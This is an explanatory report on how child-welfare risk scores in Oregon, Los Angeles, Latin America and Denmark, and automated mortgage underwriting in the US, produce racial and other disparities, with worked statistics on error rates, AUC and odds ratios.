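| Group | False positives, before | False positives, after | False negatives, before | False negatives, after |
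|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| White or Asian | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All children | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The fairness correction lowered the false positive rate only for Native American children. Black children had started with the lowest false positive rate and the highest false negative rate, so balancing the error rates meant flagging more of them. Overall, the share of children with an above-average removal score (3 or 4) rose from 21% to 24%.

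Oregon's correction also meant that two children with the same estimated risk could get different scores because of their race, which some people would regard as unfair in itself. Oregon presented its method as a way to address historical bias, but the correction could not fix any bias in the removals themselves because it counted errors by comparing predictions with recorded removals.

In May 2022 Oregon's Department of Human Services told its staff that it would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that the department cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities in investigations. Jake Sunderland, the department's spokesman, would not describe the disparities or explain the decision further. He said the algorithm could not be used with the state's new screening process, Structured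 Decision Making, which many other agencies already used.

The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press had published its review of Allegheny's tool, and Senator Ron Wyden had asked the department about racial bias. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) reports that Sunderland denied any connection with the press coverage. The withdrawal may be evidence that such tools are biased, and is often cited as such, but Oregon's public reasons do not show whether the correction failed in practice, screeners ignored the scores, or the state simply preferred the new process.

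Even a careful evaluation might have struggled to separate the effects of Oregon's changes. The state merged its local hotlines into one by April 2019 and hired about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. In its research brief, it predicted less racial disproportionality in foster care placements by the end of that year, but admitted that the effect of any single change might be hard to identify.

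### California's unused model

California's Department of Social Services spent $195,273 exploring a statewide model by a team under Putnam-Hornstein, who helped design Allegheny's tool. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) reported that, according to a spokesman, the state stopped because of its findings on racial equity. The Markup, relying on the news outlet The Imprint, describes a three-year pilot that began in 2016 and aimed to prioritize the riskiest hotline calls. A state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias.

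"Pilot" may be the wrong word for the Los Angeles County project. DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) dates the work to 2016–2018 and describes the model as "for evaluative purposes only". If so, the state based its warning on a forecast rather than on what workers did with the scores. A forecast can be a good reason to stop. In Allegheny, though, the score alone would have produced a much wider racial gap than workers produced when they used it, so a forecast based on scores could overstate the harm.

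In its response to an ethics review, California advised against using a risk model at any specific decision point but thought one might help to identify families who would benefit from services, or to manage staff. Los Angeles County based its next tool on this advice.

### Los Angeles tries again

The county had already abandoned one system, Project AURA. *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017), a post by NCCPR, an advocacy group critical of child protection agencies, attributes the decision to a 95% false positive rate. This probably means that 95% of the flags were wrong, not that the system flagged 95% of the children who were safe. Such a rate is normal when predicting very rare events, and whether it is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged families.

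The second system began in three offices in August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a LASSO model with 292 inputs that predicts foster care placement within 24 months. The model uses only child protection records, and leaves out race and geography at the request of community partners. It runs overnight, after hotline staff have decided to investigate. If a case falls in the riskiest tenth and involves a child aged 10 or younger, supervisors see an "enhanced support" label, which is meant to prompt closer supervision and earlier services.

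The developers tested the model on 69,403 records not used for training. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is calculated from them with Chouldechova's formula.

| Group | Entered foster care | Entered foster care, among those flagged | Flagged, among those who entered foster care | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.7% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 8.6% |
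| Hispanic | 13.3% | 56.2% | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| White | 12.9% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 5.4% |

Flagged children in each group have about the same chance of being placed in foster care, so the developers call the model well calibrated. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University separately checked the results by race and agreed with them. Yet the model would flag about 16% of Black children and 10% of white children, and among children who stay out of foster care, Black children are about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as white children. The developers warn that their tests cannot show whether the underlying records or past decisions were biased.

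They also checked the score against deaths, which depend less on officials' opinions. Of the 19 children in the data who died by homicide, 10 (53%) had been in an investigation that the model would have flagged, compared with 9.9% of the children who did not die. The score carries some information about danger, but the sample is tiny and the model would have missed nine of the victims.

Early figures from the Lancaster office worried critics. The Associated Press found that Black children were the subject of nearly half of the flagged investigations there but made up 22% of the city's child population. Part of that gap must have existed before the model ran, since the model scores only families already under investigation. It would be more useful to compare Black children's share of flagged investigations with their share of all the office's investigations.

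The county decided in September 2024 to adopt the tool permanently. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) reported no race-based increase in placements and no increase in racial disparities at the pilot offices, but gave no figures for either claim. The county did the analysis with the Children's Data Network, the research group that had led the model's development. With only three offices, a study could easily miss a moderate change in placements, so "no increase" may mean only that the analysts did not detect one.

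The county has since made a stronger claim about safety. In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, an addendum to the original report, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026) write that deaths and near-deaths after flagged investigations were 23% lower in the pilot offices than after equally high-risk investigations elsewhere, a difference they call statistically significant. Staff in the pilot offices also made more contacts and consultations in these cases, which could plausibly be how the label helps. But the county did not choose the offices at random, deaths and near-deaths are rare, and the addendum does not include the counts.

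The addendum also wrongly interprets the model's AUC of 0.83 as the share of test cases it classified correctly. AUC measures how well a model ranks children by risk. Since about 86% of investigated children stayed out of foster care, a model that flagged nobody would have classified more than 83% of cases correctly.

By June 2026 the county had extended the tool to its last regional office. As part of the original pilot, reviewers had also used low scores to check whether the hotline was sending investigators to Black families unnecessarily. They examined 40 investigations of Black children with low scores and no substantiated allegations, and concluded that the investigations had been appropriate. Many involved domestic violence, and many of the families needed follow-up or services.

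Despite this result, three offices began using low scores in July 2025 to find investigations they might close early. A case qualifies if it scores in the bottom half and meets other conditions, such as having no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff then review the records and decide together whether to close the case early. Over five months, 378 of the offices' 2,005 investigations qualified. All three offices reported that the software sometimes picked neglect cases that plainly needed an investigation, typically because the family had little recorded history and so got a low score.

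This could spare some families an unnecessary visit, and it is the first use of the Los Angeles model that might directly reduce investigations of Black families. It also uses the score much closer to the point of decision than California had advised. The county planned to follow the families, including any new referrals, for three months from May 2026 before extending the practice to more offices.

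## Latin America and Denmark: two audits of child risk models

Independent auditors have also examined a child risk score in Latin America and another in Denmark. The auditors in Latin America had the system's data, but their report stayed secret for six years. In Denmark, the auditors published the whole formula, so anyone can recompute the scores, but they had no data on children.

### A national alert system

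In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, audited a childhood alert system in a Latin American country for the ministry in charge of family policy. An international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The findings became public only in July 2026, when Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) summarized them in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* without naming the country.

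The dataset covered 3.9 million children, far more than the number of referred families that American hotline tools score. The model used 280 variables from seven official sources, including school and criminal records, the census and child protection agency files. Every month, local childhood offices in pilot municipalities get a list of children to prioritize, with alerts for those in the top 5% of estimated risk. The stated aim is to find children whose rights are at risk and who need support.

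The developers tested five prediction targets and chose entry into a protection program that separates the child from the family. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, they chose it because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to a violation of a child's rights. Ease of prediction is a poor reason to choose a target, because officials base their decisions partly on the same records the model uses, which will often make those decisions easier to predict than harm that nobody recorded. Many children suffer severe violations without entering such a program, because it has no room, a judge decides against separation or the agency never hears of the case.

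### Why most flags are wrong when the event is rare

The developers reported an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.94, which means that 94% of the time, a randomly chosen child who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen child who doesn't. That is very good, but AUC doesn't measure how likely a flag is to be right.

The audit's figures allow a rough estimate. About 3 in 1,000 children have the event, which here means separation from the family. The system flags the top 5%, and at that threshold it catches 73% of the events. Applied to all 3.9 million children, these figures give:

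| | Separated | Not separated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,500 | 186,500 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,200 | 3,701,800 | 3,705,000 |
| All | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.003 \times 0.73}{0.05} \approx 0.044$$

or about 4%. This is an approximation, since the system issues its lists monthly and only in some municipalities, and the share of events it catches may differ there. But the conclusion does not depend on the details. The model wrongly flags only 4.8% of the children who are not separated, but there are so many of them that they far outnumber the separated children it catches.

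A better model would hardly help. If the system flags 195,000 children and only 11,700 have the event, even perfect predictions would make just 6% of the flags correct. Raising the threshold would make more of the flags correct but would miss more of the children who are later separated. (New York's auditors also expected most of their model's flags to be wrong.)

Still, a flagged child is about 15 times as likely as the average child to be separated. The designers of Allegheny's tool use this kind of comparison to defend predictive models for prevention programs. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, point out that maltreatment is uncommon even among families who qualify for intensive home visits under simple criteria. A program using such criteria must serve many families to prevent a few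 cases. Being right 4% of the time may be good enough if a flag leads to an offer of help that parents can refuse, but it would be much harder to justify compulsory investigations on that basis.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry more about the children the system misses, about a quarter of those later separated. They recommend telling caseworkers what share of separations the model catches instead of its AUC, so that nobody dismisses an unflagged child because the model is "94 percent accurate". This is sensible, but caseworkers also need to know that about 96% of the flags are wrong.

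They also argue that the rarity of the event inflates the AUC, but rarity alone does not, because the AUC compares one child from each group regardless of group size. The figure is more likely high because the dataset includes many children with no sign of trouble in their records, who are easy to rank low. Allegheny's model had a lower AUC of 0.76, but ranking children whom someone had already reported is harder.

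### Excluded traits that still shape scores

The developers deliberately left Indigenous status out of the model, yet Indigenous children still got higher predicted risks. The ratio in the audit was 1.0 for Indigenous children, about 28% higher than the 0.78 for other children.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of Indigenous children and a fifth of other children live in poor municipalities. The model flags 8% of children in poor municipalities and 4% elsewhere, with the same rates for Indigenous and other children. It would then flag 6% of all Indigenous children and 4.8% of all other children, although it has no information about who is Indigenous. In the real system, predicted risk rose as municipal income and parents' education fell, though the audit does not establish how much of the Indigenous gap this explains.

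Leaving out Indigenous status also makes the gap harder to see, because someone with only the model's variables could not sort the children by that status and compare their scores. Eticas therefore recommended recording Indigenous and migrant status to evaluate the model, but not to calculate scores. Adding Indigenous status to the model might not shrink the gap, and could widen it if officials separate Indigenous children from their families more readily than other children.

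By contrast, the model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think migrant children were probably underrepresented in the data because many had no national identification number. They also consider these children the group most plausibly at elevated risk. If they are right, the low scores reflect missing records rather than lower risk, and some migrant children may miss out on support.

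The largest disparity concerned family history. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Some of this disparity may reflect real differences in risk, since problems can persist in families, but it can also reinforce itself, because one child's contact with the agency raises the scores of that child's relatives.

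The audit also found that the model had 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Having information about the mother on file roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction, while having information about the father was associated with a much lower chance. The auditors think the model's design assumes that mothers are the source of risk. But some of the difference may come from family structure, if a recorded father is often a sign that both parents are involved.

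None of these ratios shows by itself that the model overstated a group's risk, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report how often its predictions were wrong for each group. A clearer failure is that the system scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information, although the developers excluded them from both training and testing and nobody had checked whether their scores were valid.

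Eticas is also the only source for these findings, and it was not neutral at the outset. When the government announced the system, Eticas publicly warned that the model would act as a poverty detector. The 2026 paper also urges funders to require independent audits, which is work Eticas does itself. Publishing the report in 2020, when the ministry could have answered it, would have been the best safeguard against auditor bias. Eticas does not know whether anyone adopted its recommendations, and it assumes the system is still running.

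### Denmark's nine-variable formula

Danish municipalities must make a first assessment of every referral within 24 hours, and referrals rose by 42% between 2015 and 2019. A research team inspired by Allegheny's tool developed a score called Decision Support to help social workers with these assessments. The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tested it on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the formula through a freedom of information request, as they report in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024).

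The developers used about 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days of a referral, the child was placed outside the home, was the subject of a severe new referral, or started a preventive measure. By law, preventive measures range from practical help for parents to a place in a youth club, and the documents do not show which ones the developers included.

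LASSO, the method behind the Allegheny score, reduced about 300 variables to nine. The developers then fitted an ordinary linear regression to these nine. In everyday units, their formula is approximately

$$r = -0.035 + 0.0112a + 0.012n_{90} + 0.033n_{180} + 0.060c + 0.148v + 0.102s + 0.065m + 0.028f_5 - 0.001f_1$$

where $a$ is the child's age in years, and $n_{90}$ and $n_{180}$ are the numbers of earlier referrals in the past 90 and 180 days. The next three variables equal 1 if the referral concerns a crime by the child ($c$), physical or sexual abuse ($v$) or a parent's substance abuse ($s$), and 0 otherwise. The last three count interventions in the past 180 days ($m$) and placements outside the home in the past five years ($f_5$) and the past year ($f_1$). The software turned $r$ into a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of past cases at each score.

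Age strongly affects the score. A referral for physical or sexual abuse adds 0.148 to $r$, about as much as being 13 years older. When Hansen and colleagues scored invented children, a 17-year-old with no history got an 8, while a newborn whose parents were reported for substance abuse got a 6.

The second figure probably makes the tool look better than it is. The auditors included the newborn's current referral in the counts for the past 90 and 180 days. But cases in the developers' data averaged only 0.49 referrals in the past 90 days, and that average would be at least 1 if the current referral were included. Without the current referral in those counts, the formula gives the newborn a score of 4.

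A case from the pilot supports this reading. The tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect, which the formula can produce only if the counts exclude the current referral. The social worker had rated the child's risk at 9 and kept that rating.

Part of the explanation is that Danish authorities receive more referrals about older children and place more of them outside the home. Younger children are less able to tell anyone about abuse. The simple formula probably made matters worse. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the tool's developers, notes that most removals involve teenagers or newborns. A formula that adds the same amount for every year of age cannot represent this pattern, because if it gives teenagers high scores, it has to give newborns the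 lowest.

### Data leakage and other criticisms

The auditors also found that information had leaked from the test cases into training, because the developers had standardized their variables using all the cases before dividing them into training and test sets. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which leakage and similar errors inflated the AUC by up to 0.35. This mistake probably had a much smaller effect, because averages over 120,000 referrals hardly change when the test cases are left out.

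It would be more serious if referrals about the same child or siblings had ended up in both sets, as happened with siblings in Allegheny's first evaluation. The developers declined to share their code and test results, so outsiders cannot rule this out. An earlier version of the model had a reported AUC of 0.75. In their later study, the developers kept all referrals about one mother's children in the same set.

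A placement in the past year raises the score overall, because it also counts as a placement in the past five years, and the five-year weight raises the score by more than the one-year weight lowers it. Another criticism, that a placement in the past year lowers the score while one in the past five years raises it, is true only of the separate weights.

The auditors' objection to the prediction target is stronger. Social workers can start a preventive measure or a placement themselves, so acting on a high score can make its prediction come true. Allegheny's designers had tried to prevent this through their choice of target.

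### The developers' response and the end of testing

The pilot probably affected few families. Workers saw the score after finishing their ordinary casework, according to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), a project description from the Aarhus University center that helped develop the tool. Even so, workers changed their own risk ratings in 21% of cases after seeing the score. One worker raised a 16-year-old's rating from 4 to 8 when the tool gave a 10. The tool could well have influenced decisions if workers had seen the score earlier.

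A Danish magazine drew attention to the age bias in 2021, and the developers revised the model. The new version predicts placement outside the home within 12 months and compares each child only with referred children in the same age group. This stops teenagers from displacing infants at the top of the scale. But the comparison assumes that every age group has the same share of high-risk children, and it cannot correct a bad ranking within an age group.

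The new model leaves out ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status, but the developers use these data separately to check for bias, much as Eticas recommended in Latin America. Hansen and colleagues object that the developers claimed they found no bias by sex or ethnicity without showing the evidence. The developers acknowledged that the predictions were heavily skewed by socioeconomic class.

The developers' 2024 study also shows how much the rarity of an event affects how often a model's flags are right. Their best model had an AUC of 0.87, lower than the Latin American model's 0.94, yet about 18% of referrals with the top score led to a removal within four months. Its flags would therefore be right about four times as often as the Latin American model's, mainly because removal followed 3.35% of referrals overall, whereas only 0.3% of the Latin American children had the predicted event.

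The revised tool was never used on real cases. Outside legal experts argued that it would collect the same information about every family without considering whether each case required it. The law firm Poul Schmith, which advises the Danish state, twice concluded that the tests would be lawful. According to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022), the team nevertheless dropped them as a precaution and because it doubted that it could settle the legal question before a new children's law took effect. In an interview reported in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, the project manager told Ratner and Schrøder that the team also wanted to avoid even more public criticism.

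The researchers used fictitious cases instead. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build algorithms for child protection and found that none had been fully implemented. Gladsaxe municipality had abandoned the first, a plan to combine data from several welfare departments, after the government proposed using it to find children at risk in so-called ghettos. In July 2024, Rosholm and colleagues wrote that Danish caseworkers were not using predictive risk models in child welfare decisions.

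## Mortgage denials: what the national application records show

Most studies of child protection scores cover a single agency that shared its files. Mortgage researchers have a national record, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most American lenders to report the applications they receive and their decisions. Congress passed the law out of concern about redlining, the refusal to lend in certain neighborhoods because of the residents' race.

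Lenders deny Black applicants roughly twice as often as white applicants, according to Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) data. In 2021 journalists at The Markup found that a large gap remained after they adjusted for applicants' incomes and debts. Economists at the Federal Reserve, who could also see applicants' credit scores, found that financial differences explained most of the gap.

### What lenders report and what the public can see

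Each record covers one application and lists the lender, the loan amount, the property's area, the outcome, and the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, age and income. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added more than 50 columns to the public data, starting with applications from 2018. The new columns include the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments) and the combined loan-to-value ratio (the total of all loans secured by the home, divided by the home's value).

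Lenders also report the applicant's credit score and the automated underwriting system's recommendation, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which maintains the data, removes both from the public version to protect applicants' privacy. According to *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), the public can see which credit scoring model and underwriting software a lender used, but not the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a lender that denied an application was following the software's recommendation or overriding it.

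Each record also covers an application rather than a person. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) points out that a buyer refused by one lender may get a loan from another, so a denial in the data does not mean that the person failed to buy a home.

### Denial gaps in the newest release

The newest data cover 2025 and come from 4,782 institutions, according to the FFIEC (2026), a council of federal financial regulators. Zillow's *Black-White Mortgage Denial Gaps are Widest Where Applicants are Most Financially Stretched* uses them to compare 49 large metropolitan areas. It covers only conventional loans, which the government does not insure or guarantee, for people buying a home to live in. Lenders denied Black applicants more often than white applicants in every area, with a median gap of 10.3 percentage points.

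| Metropolitan area, 2025 | Black denial rate | White denial rate | Gap in points | Black applicants with debt payments above 50% of income | White applicants with debt payments above 50% of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 40.2% | 8.7% | 31.5 | 18.4% | 4.1% |
| Detroit | 36.6% | 12.1% | 24.5 | 12.8% | 5.4% |
| Chicago | 20.1% | 6.1% | 14.0 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Philadelphia | 15.7% | 5.4% | 10.3 | 7.6% | 3.0% |
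| Salt Lake City | 11.1% | 7.2% | 3.9 | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The last two columns matter because denials rise sharply when an applicant's debts take 50% of their income. García and Garriga found that denial rates stay between 8% and 10% for applicants between 20% and 50%, then jump by 15 to 17 points at 50%. Fannie Mae's software also applies a 50% cap. A rule that doesn't use race can therefore widen the gap wherever more Black applicants are above the cap.

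Still, debt explains only part of the largest gaps. If New Orleans lenders had denied every applicant in both groups with a debt-to-income ratio above 50%, that would account for 14.3 points of the 31.5-point gap. The other 17.2 points would have to come from applicants with lower ratios, and the public data do not show how their credit scores compared.

National denial rates depend heavily on which applications the analyst counts. For 2024, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *The State of Equitable Homeownership 2025* (2025) gives denial rates of 27.1% for Black applicants, 26.2% for Native American, 22.1% for Latino, 16.5% for white and 14.3% for Asian applicants. LendingTree's *Black Homebuyers 1.7 Times More Likely to Be Denied for Mortgages* puts the Black rate for the same year at 19.0%, compared with 11.3% for all applicants. LendingTree looked only at home purchases and included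 withdrawn and incomplete applications in the total. If 100 applications lead to 60 loans, 15 denials and 25 withdrawals, the denial rate is 15% of all applications but 20% of those the lender decided.

These choices make a large difference in San Antonio. LendingTree reports a gap of 1.5 points there for 2024, one of the smallest in the country, while Zillow reports 18.6 points for 2025, one of the largest. LendingTree compared Black applicants with all applicants, including Black applicants. It also counted loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which Zillow excluded. Those loans are easier to get and probably common in a city with many military families.

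Whether the disparity between Black and white denial rates has narrowed depends on the measure. The National Consumer Law Center's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) shows that between 2004 and 2024 the Black denial rate fell from 36.5% to 27.4% and the white rate from 20.1% to 14.0%. The gap shrank from 16.4 to 13.4 percentage points, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.8 to almost 2.

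### The Markup's analysis of 2.4 million applications

Lenders had long objected that the public data behind such comparisons lacked debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios and credit scores. When the first two became public, Martinez tested whether accounting for them eliminated the gap. The analysis covered 2,433,071 applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans that ended in a loan or a denial.

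Martinez used logistic regression, which estimates how each variable changes the odds of denial while the others stay fixed:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Black} + \gamma X$$

Here $p$ is the chance of denial, and $X$ stands for the other variables, including the other racial and ethnic groups. The Markup described the model as holding 17 factors fixed, but race is one of the 17. The other 16 include income, loan amount, both ratios, the applicant's age and the share of white residents in the neighborhood. Controlling for the share of white residents could hide some unfairness if lenders are stricter in Black neighborhoods.

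Martinez reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. The Markup summarized this as "40 to 80 percent more likely". These figures are odds ratios ($e^{\beta}$ in the formula), not ratios of chances. The odds of denial are the chance of denial divided by the chance of approval.

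To convert the first figure, take a white applicant with an 8% chance of denial, about the average in the Federal Reserve economists' data. For a Black applicant with the same values on the other variables, the chance is

$$\frac{1.8 \times 0.08}{(1-0.08) + 1.8 \times 0.08} = \frac{0.144}{1.064} \approx 13.5\%$$

The gap is 5.5 percentage points, and the Black applicant is 1.7 times as likely to be denied, slightly less than the reported 1.8. The same calculation gives gaps of 4.9 points for Native American applicants, 3.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 2.9 for Latino applicants. If a riskier white applicant has a 50% chance of denial, an odds ratio of 1.8 implies a 64% chance for a similar Black applicant. The gap is then larger, at 14 points, but the Black applicant is only 1.3 times as likely to be denied.

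Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities makes little difference when denials are rare, but it badly distorts another of Martinez's results. Applicants whose debts took at least half their income were described as "nearly 46 times as likely" to be denied as those with low debts. If lenders deny 10% of applicants with low debts, 46 times that rate would be an impossible 460%. Because the figure is an odds ratio, it implies a denial rate of about 84% for the applicants with high debts.

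The gaps also varied by place. In 89 of the 128 metropolitan areas with usable results, the odds ratio for at least one group was 1.5 or higher, and for Black applicants in Chicago it was 2.5. Lenders had a higher approval rate for white applicants earning under $100,000 than for Black applicants earning over $100,000, except among those with the heaviest debts.

### The dispute over credit scores

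In MBA NewsLink's *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis ignored credit scores and credit histories. It also said that regulators do not consider HMDA denial gaps enough to assess fair lending. The industry also complained that Martinez had left out government-backed loans, which exist partly to serve people with low scores and small down payments. Several lenders responded similarly.

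In *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), The Markup replied that it could not include credit scores because the CFPB does not release them. It added that the CFPB, which has the scores, had found racial gaps in denials even among people with the same score. The journalists said they left out government-backed loans because these have different approval thresholds and usually cost borrowers more, and because the Federal Reserve and the CFPB also analyze them separately, CBS News reported. Including them would not have removed the raw gap, since about 65% of Black applicants and 75% of white applicants got the loans they sought from the largest such program, run by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

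The journalists' answer on credit scores is weaker. A gap in denials among people with the same score means that scores don't explain the whole disparity, but they could still explain most of it. The CFPB found that the median Black applicant for a standard conventional loan in 2019 had a score of 724, about 35 points below the median white applicant's. Lenders weigh scores heavily, so Martinez's estimates probably overstate how differently they treat equally risky applicants.

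Later work with the public data has the same problem. García and Garriga studied more than 30 million home-purchase mortgage applications from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of white applicants. Among applicants to the same lender with similar recorded finances, the gap was 7.8 percentage points. García and Garriga caution that this remaining gap probably reflects differences in credit scores, savings and job stability as well as any discrimination.

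### The same question with credit scores

Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential HMDA data for 2018 and 2019. They conclude in their final paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, that observed risk factors explain most of the racial gaps in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Their 2024 working paper gives the same range, with details.

The economists began with nearly 15 million applications to buy or refinance a home. They kept the applications, about 9 million, that were for ordinary 30-year, fixed-rate loans and went through the underwriting software of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. Lenders denied 18% of the Black applicants and 8% of the white applicants. Black applicants' average credit score was 685, compared with 726 for white applicants. Black applicants also wanted to borrow more relative to the home's value, and a larger share of their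 income went to debt.

The three software systems, which may not use race or a proxy for it, declined to recommend 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues then compared increasingly similar applicants:

| Gap relative to white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' denials, no adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' denials, same software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
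| Lenders' denials, same recommendation and similar risk factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software refusals, no adjustment | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Software refusals, similar risk factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For the third and fifth rows, they sorted applicants into narrow bands of credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, and compared applicants who were in the same band on all three. They also adjusted for income, loan amount, the lender, and the county and month of the application.

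The remaining 2-point gap for Black applicants is about a fifth of the original gap and equals about one in nine denials of Black applicants. It is also well below the 5.5 points in the worked example above. The choice of loans probably does not explain the difference, because the economists found roughly similar remaining gaps for purchases and refinancing, and across loan programs. They contrast their result with that of Munnell and colleagues (1996), who found a gap of about 8 points in the early 1990s after similarly detailed adjustments.

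The main analysis covers only applications that went through the software, so it would miss any cases where lenders kept Black applicants away from the software because of their race. With the other applications included, the raw gap between Black and white applicants would have been almost 12 points. The economists repeated the comparison with those applications included and without adjusting for the software's recommendation, and the gap that remained after the other adjustments hardly changed.

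### What accounts for the last 1 to 2 points

Bhutta and colleagues argue that even this small remainder overstates discrimination, because lenders have information missing from HMDA data, such as an applicant's cash reserves. Their first piece of evidence is in the bottom row of the table. Software that was not given applicants' race still rejected Black applicants at a rate 1.5 percentage points higher than white applicants with similar recorded risk factors, so the two groups must differ on something else the software uses. But this does not help explain the gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants, whom the software rejected at almost the same rate as similar white applicants.

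They also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by how often it denied white applicants, compared with other lenders whose white applicants looked equally risky. Among the strictest third of lenders, the unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 3.8 points, compared with 0.7 points among the most lenient third. The economists infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards on unrecorded factors, and that Black applicants meet them less often. These standards also seem to help lenders avoid risky loans. Among 48 lenders with usable data on FHA and veterans' loans, borrowers from stricter lenders fell seriously behind less often, even among borrowers with similar scores and debts.

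However, discrimination could produce the same pattern. Suppose every lender raises a Black applicant's odds of denial by 30% out of prejudice. The gap would be 1.4 percentage points at a lenient lender that denies 5% of similar white applicants, and 4.5 points at a strict lender that denies 20%. The strictness test therefore separates prejudice from unrecorded risk less clearly than the economists suggest.

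Other tests also showed no clear signs of prejudice. The unexplained gap was no smaller in markets with more competition among lenders, where prejudiced lenders should lose more business. It was slightly larger in places where people more often searched Google for racially charged terms, but so was the software's own gap. At online lenders that automate much of the process, the gap between Black and white applicants was about twice as large as at other lenders. This is evidence against biased loan officers being the main cause, though those lenders' own automated rules may be unfair.

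Some unequal treatment may happen before the decision. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they could not verify as the reason for the unexplained denials, especially for Hispanic and Asian applicants. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were far more likely than similar white borrowers to report that delays had forced them to redo paperwork. A loan officer who gives some applicants less help could cause denials that look justified in the file.

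### What these studies can show about the software

The economists' own notation makes clear what they tested. They write the software's decision as $g(X, u)$ and the lender's as

$$h(X^*, u, w, r) + e$$

where $X$ stands for the risk factors in the HMDA data and $X^*$ for the same factors after the lender has checked them. The software also uses factors that HMDA data omit, $u$. The lender may consider further factors, $w$, as well as the applicant's race, $r$, and $e$ is human error. The study asks whether $h$ depends on $r$, which would be disparate treatment. It does not ask whether $g$ is fair.

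Adjusting for the software's recommendation can hide a flaw in the software. Suppose it recommends denying 20% of applicants in group A and 10% in group B, and every lender follows it. Among applicants with the same recommendation, the gap in denials is then zero, even if half of group A's denials were due to a factor unrelated to repayment.

In the table's last two rows, which describe the software itself, most of the racial gap comes from recorded factors such as credit scores and debts. The rows do not show whether the software weights these factors correctly, or whether a less discriminatory alternative would predict default about as well. The economists also counted loans that broke a program's fixed rules, so some refusals are not predictions. They explicitly set aside disparate impact and the question of whether credit reports are noisier for some groups, but they warn that lenders'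 extra requirements may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the risk of default.

Fannie Mae says its software's variables predict missed payments "across all groups", and its federal regulator reviews the system for fair lending every quarter. But a variable can predict default in every group and still overstate the risk for one, as happened with women in the online lender's data that Coots and colleagues examined. An independent test would need the software's recommendations, the borrowers' race and their later payments, and it would still have no payment records for applicants whom lenders rejected.

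The Markup's analysis shows even less about the software because it covered only lenders' final decisions. The outlet acknowledged that it could not see what Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems had decided, although it claimed in its headline to have found a "secret bias" in mortgage-approval algorithms.

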